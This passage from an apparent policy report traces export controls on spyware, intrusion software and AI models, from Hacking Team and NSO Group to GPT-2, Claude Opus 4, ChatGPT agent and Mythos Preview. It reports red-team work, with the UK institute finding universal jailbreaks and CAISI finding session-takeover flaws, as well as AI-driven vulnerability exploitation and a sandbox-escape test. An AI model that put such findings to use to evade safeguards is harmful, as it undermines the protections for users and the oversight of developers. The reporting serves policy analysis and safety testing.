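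From the start of 2015, the EU controlled this type of software under an entry that the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted in 2013. The ministry could have used those rules to review each sale, as it had first proposed, but in April 2015 it gave Hacking Team a "global licence". Human Rights Watch (2015) describes the licence as covering exports to Wassenaar members. It may have covered other countries too, because the ministry later named seven countries, including Egypt, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, to which the company had exported in 2015, and none was a member.

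The leaked e-mails contain no sign that the company persuaded officials its software was harmless. Unlike most developers, it had powerful customers who wanted it to survive.

Hacking Team said that it sold only to governments and investigated reports of abuse, and the leak also shows how it handled one such report in private. In March 2015 Citizen Lab reported that someone had again used the program against Ethiopian journalists working in the United States. Managers suspended the Ethiopian agency's account and asked for an explanation, and the agency replied that its target was a terrorist. The chief operating officer thought this made the agency's actions legal under Ethiopian law. The spokesman complained that the agency's incompetence had exposed the software. The head of operations wanted to close the account but added that "700k is a relevant sum". The company then restored access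 and offered a new contract with more training.

Hacking Team was no more open with international investigators. In June 2014 a United Nations panel monitoring sanctions on Sudan asked about sales there. The company waited until January 2015 to reply, truthfully, that it was not currently selling to Sudan. But Sudan's intelligence service had paid the company €960,000 in 2012, and the company had cut off the service only in November 2014, during its negotiations with the Italian ministry. One of its lawyers proposed telling the panel that the company was no more subject to the arms rules than somebody selling sandwiches. The panel thought the software might count as military equipment.

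The leak made all of this public in the summer of 2015, and the ministry did nothing visible for eight months. At the end of March 2016, it withdrew the global licence, two years before it was due to expire. According to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*, the official explanation was that the licence was no longer in the public interest. The ministry told Motherboard that the political situation had changed in one of the seven countries. Many people guessed that it meant Egypt, where Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, had been found tortured and dead a few weeks earlier. If so, the killing of one Italian had more influence on the ministry than two years of evidence about foreign journalists and dissidents. The company could still sell freely within the EU and apply for a licence for each sale elsewhere.

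### NSO Group and Israel's list

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, software that breaks into mobile phones. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported that governments had used it against journalists, officials and activists. NSO denied wrongdoing and said it had safeguards against misuse.

That November BIS added NSO and a second Israeli spyware company, Candiru, to the Entity List, its list of restricted organisations. The listing punishes NSO for its exports by cutting off its supplies, because nobody may send it American technology without a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. It does not control the sale of Pegasus. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cites evidence that foreign governments had used the companies' tools to target officials, journalists, academics and embassy workers.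 A committee from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments made the decision. The announcement does not describe the evidence, so the agencies may have relied on their own intelligence, published research, or both.

NSO replied that its technology helped the United States by preventing terrorism and crime. Inquirer's *US blacklists Israeli hacking tool vendor NSO Group* reports that the company also promised to present its "rigorous" human rights programme, which NSO said had already led it to drop several government customers for misusing its products. This defence was awkward because, although dropping those customers showed that NSO had some working safeguards, it also confirmed that the abuse had happened.

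American officials were not persuaded to take NSO off the US blacklist. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel lobbies hard to get controversial spy firm off US blacklist* (2021) reported that Israel's defence ministry said it would press Washington over the listing. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. In May 2025, under a new president, American officials told Stars and Stripes (2025) that they would not seek to remove the company from the list. NSO has since hired an ally of President Trump as its chairman and announced that American investors had bought it. It was still on the list in May 2026, when Michigan Public (2026) reported on its lobbying.

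Israel controls NSO's exports directly through its defence ministry, which licenses the sale of hacking tools. In about 2018 the ministry sped up approvals "to facilitate effective service to Israeli industries", according to its statement in Israel Hayom (2019). But in November 2021 it cut the list of countries where companies could sell cyber products from 102 to 37, dropping Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico (Orbach, 2021, *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*). Companies could still apply for a special permit to sell elsewhere, according to The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries*.

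The ministry did not explain the change, but sources offer three explanations, all of which may be right. Reuters' *Israel slashes list of countries that can buy cyber tech* (2021) traces it to a policy review that followed the July reports. The Record points to pressure from allies, since Israeli and French officials had just met secretly to discuss whether someone had used Pegasus against President Macron. Orbach suggests the ministry may have known the American listing was coming.

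Israel could have learned little from a warning by NSO. The company said it sold only to countries the ministry had approved, and Orbach observes that if this is true, the ministry knew about every sale. The change in 2021 was that allowing the sales did Israel more diplomatic harm. A few weeks later, according to The Jerusalem Post, the ministry began requiring buyers to sign a declaration that they would use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and that criticism of a government did not count as a crime. A government that wants to spy on its critics could still sign the declaration.

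### The intrusion-software rule

In its 2012 reply to Privacy International, Britain said that international controls on spyware would be better than a purely British rule. In December 2013, at the urging of Britain and France, the Wassenaar members added "intrusion software" to their common control list. This came two years after the Arab Spring had exposed sales of Western surveillance tools to repressive governments. Under the list's definition, intrusion software avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and it also either extracts data or changes the way a program runs so that it carries out someone else's instructions (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

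The entry controlled the products that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, such as the toolkit that Hacking Team sold to police forces, and the technology for developing intrusion software. It did not control intrusion software itself. The drafters wanted to restrict a small number of spyware companies, but people who defend computers write code that does the same things, because a security researcher usually has to exploit a flaw to prove that it exists.

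BIS proposed an American version on 20 May 2015. Companies would need a licence to export to any country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. The proposal covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find holes in their own networks by attacking them. BIS would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It would also be able to demand source code from applicants.

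Suppose a researcher in Ohio writes a few lines of code to demonstrate a flaw she found in a German company's e-mail program. Under the draft, she might have needed one licence to send the code to the company, which needed it to fix the flaw, and another to show it to an Indian colleague at the next desk. A criminal could have found the same flaw before BIS had dealt with the applications.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) that the impact of the rule "is unknown to BIS", and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research on vulnerabilities. BIS received almost 300 comments. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, objected, as did independent researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. BIS published answers to 32 frequently asked questions, but the answers provoked more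 objections, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018).

BIS withdrew the draft. In March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, wrote to the industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would ask the other Wassenaar members to delete them. The members refused that December. A year later they agreed to narrower wording, with three main changes:

- The entry now covered software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, where the old text had covered anything that operated or communicated with it. Command-and-control software is what an attacker uses to direct infected machines. An antivirus program may also have to interact with malicious code, but it does not direct an attack.
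- Software that installs updates with the permission of a system's owner or operator became exempt.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or to the response to cyber incidents, so the researcher in Ohio could send her code to Germany.

### Why the researchers' objection succeeded

The companies had several complaints about the 2015 draft, including the cost of licences and the loss of exemptions for products on general sale. The complaint that changed the international text was that the controls stopped defenders from sharing information across borders. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American negotiators, argued that the controls would "interfere with the ability of the Internet to defend itself", as quoted in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*. In its own history of the dispute,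 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) singled out the draft's scope and its effect on research and incident response.

Officials had good reason to find the researchers' objection more convincing than the claims encryption companies had made in the 1990s. They could check it by reading the definition and comparing it with everyday computer security work, whereas checking the estimates of lost encryption sales would have required figures that companies could not or would not supply. The researchers also showed that a control on dangerous software would make computers less safe, including the government's own, so officials could accept the objection without putting profits ahead of safety.

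The objections carried more weight because many of the objectors had no commercial interest. Hinck notes that human rights and internet freedom groups joined the industry in opposing the American draft, although people from the same movement had campaigned for controls on spyware. The objections were also easy to accommodate, because governments could exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response and still require a licence for a product like Hacking Team's.

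However, the original wording had applied in the EU since the beginning of 2015, and the other members were evidently not worried enough to change it in 2016. Some of the trouble came from choices BIS made in its own draft. The American request to delete the entry failed both times, so the objectors won only exemptions to a control that most Wassenaar members still wanted.

The United States adopted the control in an interim rule of October 2021, two weeks before it listed NSO. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) justified it by saying that people could use the tools for surveillance, espionage or disruption. The rule included a new exception that allows exports to most destinations without a licence. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, more than eight years after the United States had agreed to the entry.

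### Satellite images, chip design and TikTok

Human rights played little part in three other restrictions, which concerned military advantage and bargaining between the United States and China.

On 6 January 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export one kind of AI software to any country except Canada. The user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, in satellite or aerial images. The software adjusts the examples for scale, colour and rotation, trains a neural network on them, and uses the network to find the same kind of object in other images. An army could use it to search a whole country for missile launchers. BIS took comments on the rule only after it was in force.

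BIS used a special category for unlisted items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign policy reasons. BIS did not name a product or publish a test. The concern appears to have come from the government's own agencies, which use such software and know its value. In November 2018, BIS had asked for comments on possible controls over whole fields of technology, including AI, and many companies and universities had warned that broad controls would damage American research. Those warnings may have affected the scope of the rule, which followed fourteen months later and covered only programs that performed every one of the steps above.

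An entry in this category lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent place on the list. BIS extended this one in January 2021, and the control has depended on further extensions since then, so a company selling such software has to check the current list to see whether it still applies.

In May 2025, BIS sent is-informed letters to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which supplied most of the chip-design software used in China. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use, but none of the three companies had announced a dangerous new capability. Synopsys told investors it was suspending its financial forecasts. In early July, after only about six weeks, BIS withdrew the letters as part of a truce in which China agreed to speed up its exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers badly needed.

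The timing suggests that the letters were withdrawn because of the trade talks, though the companies surely wanted them withdrawn too. It is hard to see what had reduced the risk of Chinese military use between May and July. Officials may still have been sincerely concerned about that risk, since advanced chips matter to armed forces and Cadence was about to plead guilty to selling to a Chinese military university, but they were willing to trade the control away. An is-informed letter suits this purpose because BIS can cancel it as quickly as it sends it. The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were also brief, and the Commerce Department was lifting them by 1 July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

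China had used an export control in a similar way in August 2020. That month President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August the Chinese government revised its list of restricted technologies for the first time in twelve years, adding technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis. The list did not mention TikTok, but ByteDance would now need a licence to transfer the app's most valuable part, its recommendation algorithm, to an American buyer. State media published a Chinese trade professor's advice that the company should consider whether to suspend the sale talks. ByteDance said it would comply with the new restrictions.

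The American and Chinese governments both treated TikTok as a matter of national security, for different reasons. American officials said that China could use the app to collect data on Americans and influence what they saw. The Chinese government did not claim that the algorithm would be dangerous in American hands, and published no assessment of it. Its export control on the algorithm let it block the app's sale.

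### Did the makers influence the decision or only the scope?

How much a developer's claims matter depends on why a government wants to restrict the software. When the concern is human rights, the important evidence is how customers use the software, and researchers who examine victims' phones may know more about that than the company knows or will admit. When the concern is military advantage, the developer can describe its product, but an intelligence agency can better judge how useful it would be to an enemy. In a trade dispute, the danger hardly matters, and restricting a better product is more useful because the other side needs it more.

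In the encryption dispute, developers had more success changing the terms of the controls than persuading the government that controls were unnecessary. The later cases help test whether this is true more generally.

| Restriction | Main reason | What makers or their industry obtained |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy, Britain, 2012 | Encryption rules | Nothing known |
| Hacking Team, Italy, 2014 | Human rights | Reversal within weeks, then a general licence for about a year |
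| Intrusion software, Wassenaar, 2013 | Human rights | Exemptions for defenders, and years of delay in the United States |
| Satellite-image analysis, United States, 2020 | Military advantage | Possibly a narrow definition |
| Recommendation algorithms, China, 2020 | Bargaining | Nothing known |
| NSO Group, United States, 2021 | Human rights and national security | Nothing by May 2026 |
| Shorter list of buyers, Israel, 2021 | Diplomatic pressure over human rights | Special permits remained possible |
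| Chip-design software, United States, 2025 | Bargaining, on a stated military ground | Withdrawal, but through trade talks |

Most of the cases fit, but Hacking Team is a clear counterexample. The company got the Italian ministry to abandon its order in about a month, and for a year afterwards it avoided the sale-by-sale review that the ministry had thought necessary. American controls on intrusion software are a partial counterexample. BIS meant to impose a control in 2015, but objections delayed it until 2022, which is more than an adjustment of scope. Meanwhile, American companies could export many of these tools under the milder encryption rules.

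FinSpy is an odder exception, because its developer, Gamma, prompted officials to examine the program by asking how the rules applied to it. A developer can evidently cause a restriction this way without meaning to.

The firms and researchers who got the Wassenaar text changed mostly made defensive tools, which the drafters had covered by accident and officials did not want to restrict. NSO, whose product was the intended target of its listing, ran a long and expensive campaign that failed. Hacking Team had more success persuading its own government, which was also its customer.

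It is also hard to judge how often developers prevent a control altogether, because successful prevention leaves few traces. BIS publishes the names it adds to the Entity List but not those it decides to leave off. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of American agencies had approved the listing of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and more than 100 other companies, and that the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. That decision reached the press, but the public will probably never hear of a control that a developer talks officials out of in a private meeting before anyone has drafted a rule.

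## What did governments do when developers gave warnings before 2026?

In February 2019 the American AI laboratory OpenAI warned that its text-generating model GPT-2 might be dangerous. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their newest models might help someone make a biological weapon. No government seems to have restricted exports in response to any of these warnings.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, the model could write a page or more of plausible prose. Its output was reasonable about half the time on well-covered subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

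In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses that worried it: misleading news, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore published a much smaller version of the model and withheld the full model's weights, training code and data. OpenAI called this an experiment and was not sure it was the right decision. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to give the field more time to discuss the risks. It suggested that governments monitor the progress and spread of AI more systematically, and in a footnote raised the idea of penalties for misuse, but it did not ask for export controls.

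Outside researchers disagreed about the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned in MIT Technology Review whether the fanfare was justified.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version was 8% of the full size, the May version about a quarter and the August version about half. Selected partners studied the larger versions before the public got them. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had replicated the full model, so withholding it could no longer achieve much.

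In November 2019 OpenAI published the full model along with what it and its partners had learned:

- In a survey by Cornell University, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the half-size version.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause.
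- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that the warning was wrong, since for most of those nine months few people had the full model. But the warning was a poor fit for export controls. Spam and fake news are very different from the military uses that the Wassenaar criteria describe, and a control would have had little effect once OpenAI had published the full model.

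BIS was interested in AI at the time, though. Its control on satellite-image software took effect two months later, and the makers of that software had given no warning.

### Apple's "weapon"

Etzioni's remark about fanfare suggests that a warning might be good publicity. Apple had shown twenty years earlier that labeling a product dangerous can help sell it, although Apple's product was hardware and the label came from a government threshold.

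When Apple launched the Power Mac G4 desktop computer in August 1999, Steve Jobs announced that the US government classified it as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to more than 50 countries, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. A television advertisement showed the machine surrounded by tanks. The narrator said it was the first personal computer the government had classified as a weapon and called PCs with Intel's Pentium chips "harmless", according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) quotes an Apple marketing director as saying, "Boy, have we had fun with it," and reports that the magazine's reporter in Hong Kong could watch the advertisements but could not buy the computer.

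The government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the important limit for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India was 2,000. The 450 MHz G4 scored 2,775, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?*, while the Arms Control Association put desktops with Intel's Pentium III at about 1,300.

The rules were milder than the advertisement implied. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) explains that military buyers in those countries needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS. A company selling a machine like the G4 to a civilian buyer there had to notify the Commerce Department, and officials had ten days to decide whether to require a licence. Only a few countries, including Iran and North Korea, faced a near-total embargo. The G4 was controlled as a dual-use item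 because it exceeded a performance threshold, and nobody in government had called it a weapon.

Officials had also decided before the G4's launch that the limit was too low. In his *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* of 1 July, Clinton (1999) said that such computers had become commodities, which European and Asian companies could also make, and that keeping the old limits would hurt exports without making the country safer. The White House judged computers up to 6,500 MTOPS too widely available to control. The old limit still applied to the G4 for a few months only because Congress required a six-month wait before some of the changes could take effect.

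Clinton had rejected much the same argument in 1996, when he exempted encryption from the rules on foreign availability. In 1999 the government's own review supported the argument, and no agency risked losing its ability to wiretap.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS again based an export control on a number of computer operations. Its AI Diffusion Rule mainly limited exports of advanced AI chips, but it also contained the control on model weights, which covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold applied to total computation rather than speed. At a billion operations a second, a Power Mac G4 would have needed about three billion years to reach it.

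The rule used computing power as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. It was also practical, since a developer can estimate the total before training starts from the number of chips and how long they will run, and an official can check the arithmetic. A control triggered by developers' warnings would have put companies that gave them at a disadvantage to competitors that kept quiet. Tests of dangerous capabilities would have measured the danger more directly, but in early 2025 there was no agreement on which tests to use or what score should require a licence.

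The weakness of such a threshold was known by 1999, when the White House reported that national security agencies could find no definitive line between computers that were useful for military purposes and those that were not. The government also had to raise the old limits repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster. With AI models, a fixed threshold may not only catch harmless models but also miss dangerous ones, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations as training methods improve.

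On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how well it would work. The new administration said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries that it treated as second-tier. These objections mostly concerned chips, but BIS dropped the control on weights along with the rest of the rule. Officials did not say they had found that the weights of powerful models were safe to export.

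### Claude Opus 4

Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. The company's safety policy requires these protections for a model that could substantially help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 could do this and was applying the protections as a precaution.

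In one experiment, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, or 2.53 times as much, although every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic set this beside several other tests, including these:

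| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Result | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planning experiment | 2.53 times the score of the internet group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant extra risk from 5 times |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72 | No concern below 0.5; concern above 0.8 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beat experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | No design both worked and evaded screening | Success with at least one pathogen |

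The results were inconclusive. Opus 4 crossed the threshold on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions. In the planning experiment its ratio stayed below 2.8, but the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been higher. A company that wanted to avoid the extra protections could have cited the same table. Anthropic applied them, which makes its caution more believable, but it had not claimed to know that the model was dangerous.

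The protections included programs that scanned conversations and blocked dangerous material about weapons. They also included more than 100 measures against theft of the model's weights, such as a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to bypass its safeguards.

US and British officials had much more information about Opus 4 than a press release would have given them. The US AI Safety Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model for catastrophic risks from weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour before its release. The Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the month after the release. Anthropic said it would also send both institutes a minimally redacted copy of its own report on the model's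 capabilities. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons separately tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but shared only general results with the company.

### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs to complete a task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated it "High" for biological and chemical capability, the company's term for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave this rating without "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and it judged that several small improvements might together have crossed it.

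Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that would not refuse their requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but it made mistakes that could have set back a partly experienced person by months. In a separate trial with the safeguards on, people without a biosafety background answered questions about making two biological agents. They averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on questions about the first, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on questions about the second. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, and it tested the safeguards along with the model.

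The best-documented government testing of ChatGPT agent concerned these safeguards. OpenAI gave UK AISI unusual access, including versions of the model with some protections removed and the private reasoning of the programs that monitored conversations. In four rounds of testing before the launch, UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work on many different requests, and OpenAI patched them all. CAISI found two security flaws that could let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

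UK AISI independently checked OpenAI's claim about its safeguards and concluded that they had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one. For more than a year, CAISI had also been evaluating what OpenAI's models could do in biology and chemistry, but the published accounts cover repairs to the safeguards in much more detail than whether either government thought the models could help make a weapon.

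### Why no restrictions followed

Mayer Brown describes the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models as unprecedented, which implies that the 2025 warnings led to no similar controls. Officials did not publicly explain why, so their reasons can only be inferred from what they did at the time.

There is little sign that governments disbelieved the companies. British testers spent months attacking safeguards, which they would hardly have done if they thought the danger was imaginary. But both companies had said only that they were unsure, so an official could believe them and still see no urgent need for a licence.

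BIS could also act quickly, as it did when it sent the chip-design letters in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4. But there was a legal difficulty, because customers used Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent remotely and never received a copy. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such use was not an export. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would not have restricted it. This was a good reason for caution, but it did not rule out action, since the Commerce Department restricted remote access in June 2026 before Congress had passed a bill to authorise it.

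Export controls were also badly suited to the danger that the companies described. Both companies worried mainly about individuals with little expertise, who could be in the United States as easily as abroad. An export licence would not restrict those in the United States, whereas a filter that blocks dangerous answers applies to users everywhere. Export controls are more suited to keeping help from a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was far from being able to substantially help one. Britain's testers had studied OpenAI's safeguards closely, but Britain had little to license because both models came from American companies.

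Governments probably saw less need for export restrictions because developers cooperated voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute described its work as informing governments about risks and helping developers improve their security. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, similarly described the American work as promoting secure innovation. Companies gave these bodies access by agreement, and might have been less forthcoming if a bad result could have made them lose their foreign customers.

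The US government also wanted to sell American AI abroad. It had dropped the control on model weights in May, and on 23 July, six days after the release of ChatGPT agent, President Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to models. Restricting a leading American model that week would have contradicted this policy, and wanting exports gave the administration a reason to find voluntary safeguards sufficient. The export policy is the best-supported explanation for American inaction, although it does not exclude the others.

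The warnings soon became routine. OpenAI gave the main reasoning model in GPT-5 the same biological rating that August. A year later, it was rating models "High" for both biology and hacking as it released them to all ChatGPT users, including free users. Even if each rating is accurate, an export official has little reason to single out one model when new models keep getting the same rating.

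## How did governments check Anthropic's warning about Mythos?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at breaking into software. This warning was firmer than those of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI had said only that their models might be dangerous. It was also easier to check, because testers can give a model a network to attack and see how far it gets, but they cannot let a novice try to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. By 11 June British officials had published two rounds of such network tests, and an American senator had described a test on classified government systems.

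### What Anthropic claimed

Software attackers usually find a vulnerability, a flaw in the code, and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to crash the machine or take control of it. Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now do both better than all but the most skilled humans. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

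*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to find software flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to look for a flaw, and left it to work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. In one run, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

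The researchers also measured how well the model could exploit flaws that Anthropic had already found in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

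Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. If so, any company's models may gain a similar ability as they get better at programming.

Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers acknowledged that withholding them made some of their claims "difficult to verify". For some findings they instead published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Even a small change to the document produces a different string. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April. Until then, the hash doesn't help anyone judge whether the flaw is real or serious.

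Anthropic also hired security contractors to check its reports before it sent them to software makers. In 198 cases they reviewed, the contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level in 98% of cases. That is a good record, but Anthropic was paying the contractors, and they had reviewed only a small fraction of the thousands of flaws it claimed to have found.

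### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic reasoned that defenders needed a head start. If everybody got Mythos at once, attackers could find and use flaws before anyone had fixed them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the company's safety policy did not require it to hold Mythos back. That policy had triggered the precautions around Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, but this time the company made a separate decision to withhold the model because of the hacking risk.

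Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. It named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay.

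Anthropic monitored the partners' use of the model but did not block dangerous requests, because somebody testing their own network has to make the same requests as an attacker. Its April claim about safeguards therefore depended mostly on choosing the right users and keeping everyone else out. Anthropic said it would release models of this class more widely once it had protections that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

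### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before the announcement and published its first results within ten days of the announcement. The simpler tests in its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

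Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. UK AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control of the network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. A model could use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text, often a word or less, that it reads and writes) per attempt.

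A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the attack as having seven steps. Mythos Preview failed the simulation at first. The institute pointed out that the model had got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

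Some weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, along with results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | Average steps out of 32 | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | Never |
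| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, a gap as large as the one between three successes and six would turn up by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones". The success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

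The test results also depended on which version of Mythos was used. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, the Glasswing partners received the stronger version on 7 April, while some of the early tests used an earlier internal version. For several weeks, the best public evidence from governments therefore understated the capabilities of the model the partners had. A licensing official would face the same problem, since a developer can improve a model without changing its name.

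UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on small, weakly protected networks and gave it access to them at the start. The networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack poorly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

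There is a second gap between the tests and Anthropic's warning. The system card says the simulated networks that outside testers used had common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Getting through such a network takes a different skill from finding an unknown flaw in OpenBSD. In a harder external test, the model found no new way to escape from a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, which is a sealed-off environment on a computer.

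The institute's shorter hacking tasks were also no longer hard enough to show the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. The institute uses them to estimate the length of task a model can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt.

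### Who had access in Washington

American officials had less reason than the British to trust Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump announced that the government would not do business with it again.

By 19 April the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's blacklist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the agency's access. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its work includes breaking into foreign networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, did not have the model at that point. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on CISA reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what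 the model could do, but a briefing from the developer is a much weaker basis for judgment than a copy to test.

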